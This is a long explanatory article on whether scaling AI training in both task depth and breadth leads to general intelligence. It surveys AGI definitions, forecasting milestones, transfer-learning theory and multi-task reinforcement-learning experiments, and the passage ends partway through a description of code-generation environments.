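# Does scaling AI in both task depth and task breadth lead to general intelligence, and how soon?

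## What the claim says and what its terms mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system at least as capable as skilled humans across most or all cognitive tasks. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) traces the term to a 1997 article on military technologies by Mark Gubrud and credits Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel with popularizing it among computer scientists a few years later. AGI has since become a business goal, which OpenAI names in its mission statement.

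Forecasts of AGI, especially those that expect it soon, tend to assume that AI progresses in two ways. A system can gain depth by finishing harder and longer tasks of a given kind, and breadth by taking on more kinds of task. The claim is that joint scaling, which means increasing both at once with more computing power, more training tasks and harder ones, leads to general intelligence. The dispute is over whether more of the present kind of training would produce a system that does everything well, since such a system would be general by definition.

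Many forecasters predict when AGI will arrive by extending a measured trend, so their dates depend on whether scaling task depth and breadth together leads to AGI. If it does, they only have to guess when. If it doesn't, the trend can keep rising for years without reaching AGI.

### Depth and breadth as a grid

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind reviewed nine existing definitions of AGI and related ideas, then proposed a grid. Its rows measure performance, which they equate with depth, by comparing a system with people at a given task. Its columns measure generality, or breadth, as the range of tasks on which the system reaches a chosen level of performance. Breadth therefore depends on the depth required, so a chatbot that counts as broad at a low level of performance can count as narrow at a higher one.

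| Level | Threshold | Narrow (a clearly scoped task or set of tasks) | General (a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | none | calculator software | crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1, Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, as of 2023 |
| 2, Competent | at least 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Watson | none in 2023 |
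| 3, Expert | at least 90th percentile | Grammarly | none in 2023 |
| 4, Exceptional | at least 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none in 2023 |
| 5, Superhuman | better than all humans | AlphaFold | none in 2023 (this cell is artificial superintelligence) |

The percentiles are relative to people who have the relevant skill, so a system's English prose is compared with that of literate, fluent adults. Level 4 was called "Virtuoso" in the original version, and some of the literature still uses that name. A general system's level is the one it reaches on most tasks, even if it does better on a few. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT Competent at short essays and simple code but Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and factual accuracy, so they put it at Level 1 in the general column.

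That placement is three years old, and Futures of Intelligence (2026), a personal forecasting page, moves the frontier models of early 2026 up to Competent. The move is plausible, but the grid has no test that could confirm it. Morris and colleagues called their own assignments approximate, proposed no benchmark, and left open which tasks belong in the general column and what share of them a system must pass. They guessed that the share should be very high but probably below 100%, since individual people aren't consistent across all tasks either.

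The grid is based on six principles for defining AGI. The definition should concern what a system can do, regardless of how it works. It should include both generality and performance. It should cover cognitive tasks and metacognitive ones, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help, but leave physical tasks optional. It should require only a demonstration that the system can do the work, not deployment. The test tasks should resemble things people value in real life, even when those are harder to score. Finally, the definition should mark stages of progress toward AGI instead of a single endpoint.

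The part about learning matters most for the scaling claim. Morris and colleagues argue that no developer can optimise a system in advance for every possible use, so a general system must be able to learn skills it lacks. Taken strictly, this means that a system that has mastered ten thousand tasks but cannot learn another is not general. They are less strict about testing, and list as an open question whether some tasks, such as metacognitive ones, should be compulsory.

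### Degrees of generality

Two columns are few for a property that varies this much. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, call the grid a valuable starting point but insist that generality comes in degrees and is not binary. Above a null value for systems that can do nothing in any domain, they propose five:

- G.1, single speciality: the system masters one task, such as one game, and cannot transfer the ability even to close relatives.
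- G.2, task domain mastery: it masters a family of tasks with a common structure, such as board games.
- G.3, multiple task domain mastery: it works across domains that call on different abilities, for example linguistic, logical and creative ones.
- G.4, majority task domain mastery: it works across most human cognitive domains.
- G.5, fully general: it can do the entire suite of human cognitive tasks.

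Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, at G.1 and Waymo's self-driving car at G.2. They rate both ChatGPT-3.5 and the later Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools at G.3, but place Claude one step higher for the complexity of the goals it can pursue. On these ratings, the newer model gained something like depth but no breadth. That may be an artefact of the scale, since G.3 covers everything from a handful of domains to just short of most of them, and a model could broaden considerably without its rating changing.

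The scale also changes what it measures at higher levels. Transfer, or the lack of it, defines G.1. From G.3 upwards, only the number of domains a system can handle counts, regardless of how it came to handle them. That number depends on where one draws the borders between domains. Spatial reasoning, for example, may cover more than one domain. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) reports an argument that agents trained on tasks measured in centimetres, such as surgical suturing, will fail on tasks measured in kilometres, such as urban planning. If that is right, a list of domains that looks complete may have large gaps.

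### How developers train and test a model

Most of the systems in this dispute are large language models, which are trained in two main stages. In the first, pretraining, a developer runs a very large body of writing through a neural network and repeatedly adjusts the network to predict the next fragment of text. The model learns some translation, arithmetic and legal prose without anyone choosing them as tasks, because all of them occur in the writing.

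Reinforcement learning (RL) comes afterwards. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel quote the standard textbook, by Sutton and Barto, which defines RL as learning from interaction what to do "so as to maximize a numerical reward signal". The model attempts a task, a program or another model scores the result, and the training procedure makes behaviour that scored highly more likely. The model trains in an environment, a setting with its own rules, tools and reward. One environment can hold many tasks. For instance, a copy of a software project can include several hundred bugs to fix and automatic tests to check each fix. Developers choose the tasks in RL, so this is the stage at which a company can deliberately add breadth or difficulty.

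Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Better algorithms achieve more with the same number of operations, so forecasters often use effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. After training, a model can use more compute on a single question by writing out intermediate steps and checking them before it answers. This thinking time can raise a test score without any change to the model, so a fair comparison of two models has to state how long each could think.

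A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Testers use held-out tasks, which developers keep out of training, to find out whether a model has learned anything beyond its training examples. Held-out tasks can test two different things. Fixing a held-out bug in a familiar kind of software shows that the model can handle new instances of something it has practised. This is still coverage, which is competence gained by training on a task or on ones very like it. Success on a held-out *kind* of task, such as tax law after RL on only software and mathematics, can show transfer, which is improvement on tasks that developers did not train on.

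Pretraining complicates even this, because the text will have contained some tax law. The score on tax law is less informative than how it changes when developers add training on other things.

### Three claims under one name

"Scaling depth and breadth leads to general intelligence" can mean two different things, and people who deny it usually take it to mean a third.

The transfer claim is that a model trained on enough kinds of hard task learns something they share, such as planning or recovering from its own mistakes, and applies it to tasks it wasn't trained on. Good evidence would be that scores on held-out kinds of task rise as developers add more kinds of task to the training mix while keeping the total amount of training constant. This evidence is stronger the less the held-out tasks resemble the trained ones. Gains would count against the claim if they were limited to the trained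 tasks and similar ones, or if they stopped after the first few additions to the mix. It would be even stronger evidence against the claim if training a model deeply in one domain made it worse in others.

The coverage claim does not require a system to generalise well. The argument is that valuable tasks are many but finite, and a company with enough money can build environments for nearly all of them. A system trained this way might generalise poorly and still do most office work, so flat scores on held-out kinds of task would not count against the claim. Evidence for it would be systems becoming competent in one occupation after another, soon after developers start training for each, at a cost per occupation that somebody will pay. Evidence against it would be a large class of tasks whose results nobody can score cheaply enough to train on, or jobs that a model can't do despite passing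 every component task, because so much of the work consists of situations nobody listed.

Morris and colleagues' point about optimising in advance is an objection to coverage in particular. Its strength depends on how quickly new tasks appear compared with how quickly developers can train for them, perhaps with AI helping to build the environments. The objection is much stronger for a scientist's work than for an insurance clerk's.

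The missing-ingredient claim is that neither route suffices, because present methods lack something that more compute and more tasks won't supply. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecasting model with commentary, one forecaster scorns most such arguments and describes the last ten years as a series of supposed limits that researchers overcame. He still finds two candidates plausible: continual learning, meaning lasting improvement from experience after training has ended, and data efficiency, the ability to learn from few examples. The claim is easy to make unfalsifiable, since a critic can always name a new ingredient when the last one is found. It becomes testable when the critic names in advance a failure at something ordinary people manage. The critic is right if that failure persists while compute and training tasks grow by large factors and a new mechanism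 then fixes it, and wrong if more of the same training reduces it.

Being right about a missing ingredient would not settle the date, though. A laboratory could find it next year, or it could take decades.

A rising benchmark score alone is consistent with all three claims. The model may have transferred skill from other tasks, its developers may have trained it on tasks very similar to the benchmark, or the benchmark may not test for the missing ingredient.

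### What would count as arrival

Forecasters use similar names for different milestones, and five of these milestones recur. The first is AGI as defined by the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a standing survey of AI scientists, economists, forecasters and others. That definition appears in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The second is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), used in surveys of AI researchers. The third is weakly general AI, from *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), a question on the public forecasting site Metaculus. The last two, Automated Coder and TED-AI (Top-Expert-Dominating AI), come from the AI Futures Project.

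| Milestone | How good the system must be | At which tasks | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI (LEAP) | better than the 90th-percentile professional, on 2025 performance | at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every primarily non-physical occupation | commercially available; costs at most 5 times the equivalent human labour |
| HLMI | better and cheaper than human workers | every task, physical ones included | no human help |
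| Weakly general AI (Metaculus) | four fixed pass marks | a Turing test, common-sense pronoun puzzles, SAT mathematics, one Atari game | one unified system |
| Automated Coder | as productive alone as a lab's whole coding staff working without AI | coding at a leading AI lab | at most 5% of the lab's compute |
| TED-AI | at least as good as top human experts | virtually all cognitive tasks; in the model, 95% of US remote jobs | a large tech company's resources and three months to prepare |

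The wording for HLMI in the table follows Futures of Intelligence. The AI Futures Project paraphrases the same survey milestone as machines outperforming humans "in every possible task", and notes that the survey also asked about the full automation of all occupations. The median answers to the two questions were nearly seventy years apart. This is odd, since a machine that outperforms people at every task should be able to do every job, and it suggests that small changes of wording can move a forecast more than most evidence does. The LEAP definition also varies. A footnote on the Forecasting Research Institute's page describes AGI as a system that beats the *top* human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is stricter about depth and vaguer about breadth than the wording in the table.

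Metaculus sets by far the lowest bar. Its question described all four criteria as easy for a typical college-educated person, yet an earlier title called this "Artificial General Intelligence" without "weakly". The Atari criterion is the most relevant to the scaling claim because it requires data efficiency. The system has to learn *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms from less than 100 hours of play.

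A system could meet several of the other definitions through coverage alone. LEAP's definition doesn't require the system to learn anything new, and it compares the system with how well professionals performed in 2025. TED-AI allows three months of preparation with a large company's resources, which leaves room for a lot of job-specific training. HLMI is harder to reach through coverage, because the list of tasks in "every task" has no end. *A Definition of AGI* instead scores models across ten cognitive domains.

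The Automated Coder milestone mostly measures depth. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project described it as an AI for which the leading company would sooner fire its human software engineers than give up using AI for coding. Its forecasters expect it to speed up AI research, leading to the Superhuman AI Researcher, which can also replace a lab's human researchers, and eventually to TED-AI. Their model relies on the scaling claim when it translates skill at AI research into general ability, a step they concede is "very rough".

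Theoretical evidence comes first, since it can show when learning many tasks should help with a new one. Controlled experiments come second because only in experiments do researchers vary the training tasks and measure the effect on other tasks. Records of compute and of performance on long and varied tasks come third. They are much richer, but they don't separate transfer to new tasks from coverage of those tasks in training. Single discoveries and failures bear mainly on the missing ingredient, and results from companies show what holds up in real work. Forecasting models and expert surveys come last because they draw on all the other evidence.

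## What theory says about learning many tasks well

Researchers have tried to define general intelligence as a quantity and to prove when practice on some tasks helps with others. Their theorems can show what the world's tasks would need to have in common for the transfer claim to be true. But each theorem holds only for learners and tasks that meet its assumptions, so none can settle whether today's models will become general.

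### A formula that adds up performance everywhere

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, condensed many definitions from psychology into one: "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then wrote it as a formula for the universal intelligence $\Upsilon$ of an agent $\pi$:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_\mu^\pi$$

- $\pi$ is the agent, meaning any rule that picks the next action from everything that has happened so far.
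- $\mu$ is an environment, which answers each action with an observation and a reward. A game, a puzzle or a job can be one.
- $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, a number between 0 and 1.
- $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.

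Each extra bit of description halves an environment's weight. $V$ measures depth in one environment, and summing over all environments adds breadth. Great depth in one environment adds little to the sum. Legg and Hutter's example is Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, which has a very high $V$ in chess. But chess takes a fairly long program to describe, so its weight is small, and Deep Blue does badly everywhere else. A crude agent that only keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after each observation scores higher, because it can exploit simple patterns almost anywhere.

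Nobody can compute $\Upsilon$ because it depends on $K$, which is uncomputable. To be sure that a program is the shortest one that produces a given output, one would have to know which shorter programs would eventually produce it and which would run forever, and no general procedure can determine that. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, call the measure "only asymptotically computable", so a practical test has to approximate it.

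The weights are also disputed. Legg and Hutter justify them by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions across a wide range of environments but rejects this justification. The choice of weights matters because it could change how agents rank. Legg and Hutter themselves suspected that humans, whose brains are specialised for human senses, might not score very high, so a high $\Upsilon$ is a different target from competence at human work.

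The formula bears on the coverage claim because its weights add up to no more than 1, so some finite list of simple environments holds nearly all the weight. An agent prepared for everything on that list would score close to the maximum even if it were useless elsewhere. The list might be astronomically long, and the agent would still have to work out which environment it was in. Even so, $\Upsilon$ depends only on the agent's results, not on how it achieved them. This seems to conflict with Legg and Hutter's own remark that dealing with a hard problem immediately is a matter of experience, not intelligence.

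### What "no free lunch" rules out

According to the no-free-lunch theorems of the 1990s, as summarised in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019), any two optimisation algorithms perform equally well on average across all possible problems. An algorithm can beat chance on some problems only by suiting them, and it does worse than chance by as much on others. The theorems therefore look like a proof that general intelligence is impossible.

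A number puzzle from Legg and Hutter's paper shows why. Most people continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The polynomial $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth. If every continuation were equally likely, a learner that answers 10 would do no better on average than one that answers 58, and practice on other sequences would not help.

But real problems are not a random sample of all possible problems. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (Goldblum et al., 2023) points out that nearly all sequences of a given length have no description much shorter than themselves. Fewer than one in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits. An average over every possible problem is therefore mostly an average over noise. The paper argues that such incompressible data are extremely uncommon in practice,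 that real problems share a lot of structure, and that neural networks suit this structure well. A preference for simple answers is enough to learn from data that have short descriptions.

So the theorems rule out a learner that is best at everything with no assumptions about the world, but not one that is good at all the tasks people care about. Chollet accepts this limit and applies it to humans too. People easily find nearly the shortest route through a small set of points, but when asked for the *longest* route, they do worse than one of the simplest rules a program could follow. He concludes that "universal" intelligence is an unsound goal, but that matching the human range is a reasonable one. Forecasters usually define AGI by comparison with human workers, so the no free lunch theorems don't rule out their milestones. It is still unclear how much structure different kinds of human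 work share.

### How related tasks make each other cheaper

Every learner starts with a bias, a restriction on the kinds of answer it will consider. Engineers used to choose it by hand. Baxter (2000), in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, asked when a machine could learn a good bias from many tasks instead. He gives the example of handwriting recognition. Correcting small rotations and shifts in an image helps with every character, so a learner that discovers this step on some characters should need fewer examples of the rest.

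Baxter proved that, for a neural network whose tasks share a set of features, the number of examples needed per task grows no faster than

$$a + \frac{b}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of tasks, $a$ reflects what one task would need if the learner already had the right features, and $b$ reflects how many possible sets of features it has to choose from. The tasks split the cost of finding the features, but each pays $a$ by itself. Suppose $a$ is 10 and $b$ is 1,000, ignoring the constant factors in the theorem:

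| Tasks learned together | Examples per task | Examples in total | Total if each task were learned alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,010 | 1,010 | 1,010 |
| 10 | 110 | 1,100 | 10,100 |
| 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 101,000 |
| 1,000 | 11 | 11,000 | 1,010,000 |

Increasing the number of tasks from one to a hundred cuts the examples needed per task from 1,010 to 20, but increasing it further to a thousand only cuts them to 11.

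These figures are for the tasks in the training set. A guarantee for *new* tasks requires enough training tasks as well as enough examples of each, and the required number of tasks grows in proportion to $b$. After that training, the learner needs only about $a$ examples to learn a new task. In an experiment that Baxter describes, he and Peter Bartlett trained a measure of similarity on 400 Japanese characters and then used it, unchanged, to learn 2,600 new ones.

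The guarantee's main assumption is that the old and new tasks come from the same probability distribution, which Baxter calls the environment (a looser use of the word than in RL). Success on Japanese characters carries over to more Japanese characters, but the theorem offers no guarantee for faces. Baxter also points out that the theorem doesn't guarantee low error on every task in the distribution, because it limits only the average error. If the average error on new tasks is at most 5%, as many as one task in ten could still have an error of 50%.

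The numbers in the theorem are also far from practical. Suppose a developer wants 95% confidence that the average error on new tasks, measured from 0 to 1, is within 0.1 of the average on the training tasks. Baxter's formula gives about 130,000 training tasks even at the lowest possible complexity. That many tasks would be sufficient but may be far more than necessary, so his result is better evidence of how the saving scales than of how large it is.

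### Why more tasks may not mean more breadth

Baxter assumes that training tasks are drawn at random, but AI developers choose theirs, and a thousand chosen tasks can all exercise the same few abilities. *On the Theory of Transfer Learning* (Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin, 2020) replaces the random draw with a condition that the tasks must meet.

In their model, a shared representation $h$ turns the raw input into a set of features, and each task adds a small function $f$ that turns the features into an answer. A learner first finds $h$ from $t$ training tasks with $n$ examples each. It then keeps $h$ fixed and learns a new task's $f$ from $m$ fresh examples. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the error on the new task, over and above the best possible, is at most

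$$\frac{1}{\nu}\sqrt{\frac{C(H) + t\,C(F)}{nt}} + \sqrt{\frac{C(F)}{m}}$$

Here $C(H)$ is the complexity of the set of representations the learner chooses from, $C(F)$ is the much smaller complexity of the task-specific functions, and $\nu$ is the diversity of the training tasks. The first part is the error left over from learning the shared representation, which shrinks with more training examples and grows as diversity falls. The second part is the error from learning the new task's function, which depends only on $C(F)$ and the number of examples from the new task. Without the earlier training, a learner would have to learn the whole representation from those new examples too.

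Training tasks are diverse, in the exact sense used here, if any representation that does nearly as well on them as the true one also does nearly as well on the *worst* new task. If the diversity parameter $\nu$ is 0.1, a shortfall of one percentage point on the training tasks allows a shortfall of ten on a new one. In the simplest version of the model, each task is a weighted sum of features, and the training tasks are diverse when their weights span the feature space. Suppose a new task requires information about spatial layout and none of the training tasks does. The learner then can't distinguish a representation that captures layout well from one that doesn't capture it at all, since both fit the training data equally well. Tripuraneni and colleagues describe transfer as impossible in this case, and adding a million more tasks that don't use layout would not change that.

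The bound also depends on depth, meaning the amount of practice on each task. With $n$ fixed, adding tasks reduces the error from learning $h$ but leaves an error from each task's own function. More practice on each task reduces both errors, provided that the tasks already span what the new one needs. In earlier work by Maurer and others, which Tripuraneni and colleagues cite, only extra tasks could improve the main part of the bound, not extra practice on the same tasks. The results differ because the later one assumes that the tasks are diverse. This implies that developers could gain more from ten well-chosen kinds of task than from a thousand variations on one.

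The result depends on strong assumptions. All tasks must share one true representation, the learner's candidate representations must include it, and every task must draw its inputs from the same distribution. Tripuraneni and colleagues leave relaxing the last two assumptions to future work. They also keep the representation fixed when learning the new task, whereas developers often adjust the whole network.

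### What an agent must know to reach distant goals

Baxter and Tripuraneni et al. studied learning from labelled examples, whereas agents have to act. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel et al. (2025) derived what an agent must have learned about its surroundings if it can reach many multi-step goals.

The environment has a finite number of states. Each action leads from one state to another with a fixed probability, and the agent can see the current state and get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences, and its depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. For example, a repair robot's goal might be either to carry out a sequence of repair steps or to find an engineer. The agent has a failure rate $\delta$ if, on every goal up to depth $n$, its chance of success is at least $(1-\delta)$ times that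 of the best possible agent.

Richens and colleagues proved that anyone who can watch such an agent choose between goals can work out the environment's rules from its choices. The method is to offer it two incompatible goals and see which it pursues. If the choice is between making a given transition happen more than 30 times in 100 attempts and making it happen 30 times or fewer, a competent agent will favour the likelier one. Moving the threshold until the agent switches reveals roughly how likely the transition is. For a transition with probability $P$, the error in that estimate is at most

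$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The agent's model must therefore be more accurate as goals get deeper, and can be less accurate as the tolerated failure rate rises. For a transition that happens half the time, an agent with a 10% failure rate on goals of up to 51 sub-goals must have the probability right to within about 0.105. At 501 sub-goals, the margin falls to 0.033. Even an agent with a 90% failure rate at 501 sub-goals must be within 0.1. Rare events are an exception. For a transition with a one-in-a-thousand chance, the first agent's margin is more than six times the probability itself, so the agent could know very little about the event, which is a concern for automating jobs in which rare events are most of the difficulty.

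A second theorem covers agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Such an agent can be optimal at every one-step goal and still reveal nothing about the transition probabilities. In this setting, an agent can learn a broad range of one-step tasks without a world model, but it needs one for tasks deeper than one step.

Richens and colleagues also tested agents that violate the theorem's assumptions. They trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, and every agent failed completely at some goals. The average error in the recovered model was still lower for agents that could handle deeper goals, and it fell with depth at about the rate the theorem gives.

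This is the most encouraging theoretical result for the transfer claim. The proof assumes competence at only a small set of simple goals, roughly equal in number to the goal depth. An agent trained to achieve those goals must know enough, in principle, to plan for any goal in the same environment.

The theorem covers only new goals in an environment whose rules stay the same, which is a large restriction. Richens and colleagues compare it with an earlier theorem about agents that adapt to changed environments, and conclude that those agents need strictly more knowledge, particularly of what causes what. An agent that can reach any goal in one company's accounting system might need to learn another company's from scratch. The theorem also does not show whether an agent uses the knowledge in its behaviour to plan. It is as much evidence against easy progress as for it, because training a general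 agent must be at least as hard as learning an accurate model of the world it acts in. Where nobody can learn such a model in advance, Richens and colleagues expect agents to need some learning on the job, which is close to what others call continual learning.

Their proof assumes that the agent sees the full state of the environment, but few office workers do. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) makes the same claim without that assumption.

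### Can developers simply buy skill?

Chollet's objection to most AI benchmarks starts with the difference between human and machine chess players. Nobody is born knowing how to play, so a person who plays very well must have used a general ability to learn, and could have used it to learn something else. A machine can play very well without that ability. In the 1970s many researchers expected that a champion chess program would need planning, learning and the rest of human thought, but Deep Blue won by search. Its designers found that neither the program nor what they had learned in building it carried over to anything but similar board games.

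He argues that developers can make a system more skilled by building in prior knowledge, as Deep Blue's designers did, or by adding training data. He illustrates the effect of adding data with a lookup table that answers each new situation with whatever worked in the most similar one on record. More data makes the table more skilled but doesn't improve its ability to generalise, which is minimal. With unlimited data, it can "solve" any task, such as a video game, because some recorded situation will always be close enough.

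Adding more tasks to a test does not fix this, because developers still know the tasks and can prepare for each. Chollet counts only success on tasks that neither the system *nor its developers* have seen. He therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills over some range of tasks, given its prior knowledge, its experience and how much the new tasks differ from the old. His test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), consists of unfamiliar puzzles that require little prior knowledge.

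Chollet's main practical example was OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2. It trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top players, but only in a version with 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. When OpenAI opened it to the public, players who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it within days. In 2019, Chollet took this and similar results as evidence that deep learning works much like his lookup table, though he allowed that later methods might generalise better. His definition has held up better than his claim about deep learning, which can only be checked with newer systems.

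Other papers question the definition itself. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all people ordinarily mean by the word. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that a definition tied to one class of abstract puzzle may measure aptitude for those puzzles rather than intelligence.

The two objections give the coverage claim little support, but it hardly needs them, because its supporters can accept nearly everything Chollet argues. He concedes that using data to gain skill is a fair strategy when skill is the goal. A giant lookup table, for example, could meet LEAP's definition of AGI and have almost no intelligence in Chollet's sense.

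Chollet's argument is strongest on the amount of data that coverage requires. A lookup table needs examples close to every situation it will be used in. If ten features of a task can each take ten values, there are ten billion combinations, and an eleventh feature makes it a hundred billion. Chollet cites evidence that 30 million recorded driving situations were too few for a network to learn to drive by imitation. Coverage without any transfer seems practical only for tasks that vary little or that a computer can simulate easily. For most office work, the learner would probably have to fill large gaps between its examples, which requires some transfer.

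Baxter's formula helps show where the remaining disagreement lies. Pretraining is like supplying the $b$ examples once. A customer who wants a model to learn one more job cares only about $a$, the number of examples the next task needs, and might reasonably call a model general if $a$ is small. Chollet also counts prior knowledge and experience, so by his measure the same model can look inefficient. His measure is a better guide to how the system works, but $a$ matters more for forecasting automation. If $a$ falls as developers train on more occupations, the training is transferring to new jobs, whereas if it stays level, developers are having to train for each job separately.

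### Where real work may break the assumptions

The theorems establish that transfer can, in principle, be large. When tasks share structure and the training tasks together use all of that structure, a new task can need a small fraction of the training it would need alone. Competence at deep goals also requires knowledge that is useful for other goals. Whether these results apply to the work of accountants or engineers depends on conditions that nobody has verified.

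The assumption that all tasks come from a single distribution is the most doubtful. Developers favour tasks that a program can score easily, so the training set over-represents software and mathematics and leaves out much of management, teaching and negotiation. A guarantee about average performance on the first group doesn't extend to the second. A developer could reply that all these jobs draw on the same reasoning. That may be right, but it restates the spanning condition, and nobody can check that condition by calculating $\nu$, because $\nu$ depends on the true representation, which nobody has. Only tests on kinds of task held out of training can settle the question.

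Baxter also warns in *Theoretical Models of Learning to Learn* (2020), his own overview, that his models offer little insight into RL. A model trained by RL chooses its own actions and so affects which examples it sees, and the $a + b/n$ result doesn't account for this. The world-model theorem covers action but assumes fixed rules, and in many jobs the software, the law and the customers change every year.

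The number of training environments is therefore a poor measure of breadth. Fifty tasks, each from a different trade, may cover a wider range than ten thousand coding tasks.

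## Experiments that widen the range of training tasks

Researchers can test the transfer claim directly by training copies of one model on different numbers of tasks and comparing them on tasks that none of them were trained on. They ran these experiments first on game-playing agents and later on language models. Training on more kinds of tasks usually raises scores on the held-out tasks. But most held-out tasks resemble the training tasks, so it is harder to tell how far the gains extend to less similar ones.

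### Earlier results with games and instructions

In December 2019 Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues at OpenAI released Procgen, a set of 16 video games in which a program generates every level. Their agents overfitted when trained on small sets of levels, and in some games needed as many as 10,000 training levels before they played new levels about as well as old ones. Because the new levels came from the same games, this is closer to a test of how well training covered each game than of whether skills transfer to different games.

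DeepMind also varied the games, training its XLand agents (2021) on about 700,000 of them in a simulated 3D world. The agents earned some reward on nearly every held-out game that a person could play. AdA (2023), an agent trained in a larger version of XLand, could work out unfamiliar tasks within minutes, about as fast as people. It did better when DeepMind enlarged the pool of training tasks from 200 million to 25 billion. But all these tasks shared the same simulated physics and controls.

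Gato (2022), also from DeepMind, was a single network that learned 604 tasks, including playing Atari games, captioning images and stacking blocks with a robot arm. Its abilities were mostly limited to the tasks it had trained on. It needed further training to do each held-out task, and its earlier training helped with some of these tasks but not with an Atari boxing game.

Chung, Hou and colleagues at Google (2022) produced Flan-PaLM by training the language model PaLM to follow written instructions on up to 1,836 tasks. Scores on held-out benchmarks rose with the number of tasks, but most of the gain came from the first 282. The researchers suggested that the later tasks may have been too similar to the earlier ones, or that the training may mostly have taught the model to express knowledge it already had. Both possibilities also make the newer experiments harder to interpret.

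### One puzzle practised deeply or 256 practised briefly

Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2026) ran the cleanest recent experiment, *RLVE*, for which they wrote 400 environments by hand. Each consists of a question template, a program that generates problems at a chosen difficulty, and a program that checks the answer. The environments include Sudoku, integrals, sorting and many puzzles from programming contests. The model must solve the problems by reasoning, without running code. Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. In the integration environment, for example, the program picks a function, differentiates it and gives the model the derivative to integrate, so the program never has to integrate anything itself.

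Training in each environment starts with the easiest problems and moves up a level when the model gets at least 90% of the hardest current ones right. A single environment can therefore supply unlimited problems of increasing difficulty.

Zeng and colleagues set aside 50 random environments for testing, with 50 problems from each. They trained four models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, on nested sets of 1, 4, 16 and 256 of the remaining environments. The smallest set contained only multiplication. The next added division, a number game and sorting. Everything else about the training stayed the same, so a model trained on 256 environments practised each one far less.

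In all four models, accuracy on the held-out environments rose with each larger set of training environments. The results are published as curves without a table, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size. The model trained only on multiplication had as much practice as the others, on problems that got harder as it improved. It still did worst on the held-out puzzles, which suggests that in this setting depth in one task did not make up for a lack of breadth.

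Part of the gain could still come from training on puzzles that resemble the held-out ones. The held-out set includes a skyscraper puzzle, a countdown number game, a subset-sum problem and a minimum-spanning-tree problem. The set of 256 training environments includes a close variant of each, while the set of 16 includes none. Adding environments at random makes it more likely that a held-out puzzle has a close variant in the training set, which would raise held-out scores even if the model learned nothing general. Zeng and colleagues could have tested for this by separately reporting scores on the puzzles without close variants.

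The held-out problems were also easy, at difficulty levels 0 to 4, whereas some environments reached level 12 in training. In a related path-finding environment, level 4 is a network of only seven points. The experiment therefore tests whether breadth helps with simple versions of new puzzles, not hard ones.

Results on outside benchmarks are better evidence of transfer. Zeng and colleagues took a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had stopped improving after more than 20,000 GPU-hours of RL on 136,000 problems. Training it on all 400 environments for another 1,100 GPU-hours raised its average on six benchmarks of mathematics, coding and logic by 3.37 percentage points, while continuing the original training for 3,600 GPU-hours raised it by 0.49. None of the environments imitates these benchmarks, although many are mathematical or algorithmic. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the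 number of environments, because the two sets of training data also differ in subject and in whether the difficulty adapts.

Depth mattered as well. When Zeng and colleagues trained models on all 256 environments with a fixed range of difficulty, the models did worse than with adaptive difficulty, even though the fixed range included every level that the adaptive training reached. A model stops learning from an environment once it has mastered the hardest problems there, and it rarely earns a reward if most of the problems are too hard. Increasing depth and breadth together worked better here than adding environments alone, but only because the difficulty rose with the model's ability in each environment separately.

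### Four ways to ask about a program

Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data*, asked whether a fixed number of problems is better spent on one environment or several. They compared 20,000 problems from one environment with 5,000 from each of four, using a model with 8 billion parameters. The four environments ask different questions about short programs:

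- Induction: write a function that turns the given inputs into the given outputs.
- Abduction: given a function and its output, find an input that produces it.
- Deduction: given a function and an input, predict the output.
- Fuzzing: find a valid input that makes a test of the function fail.

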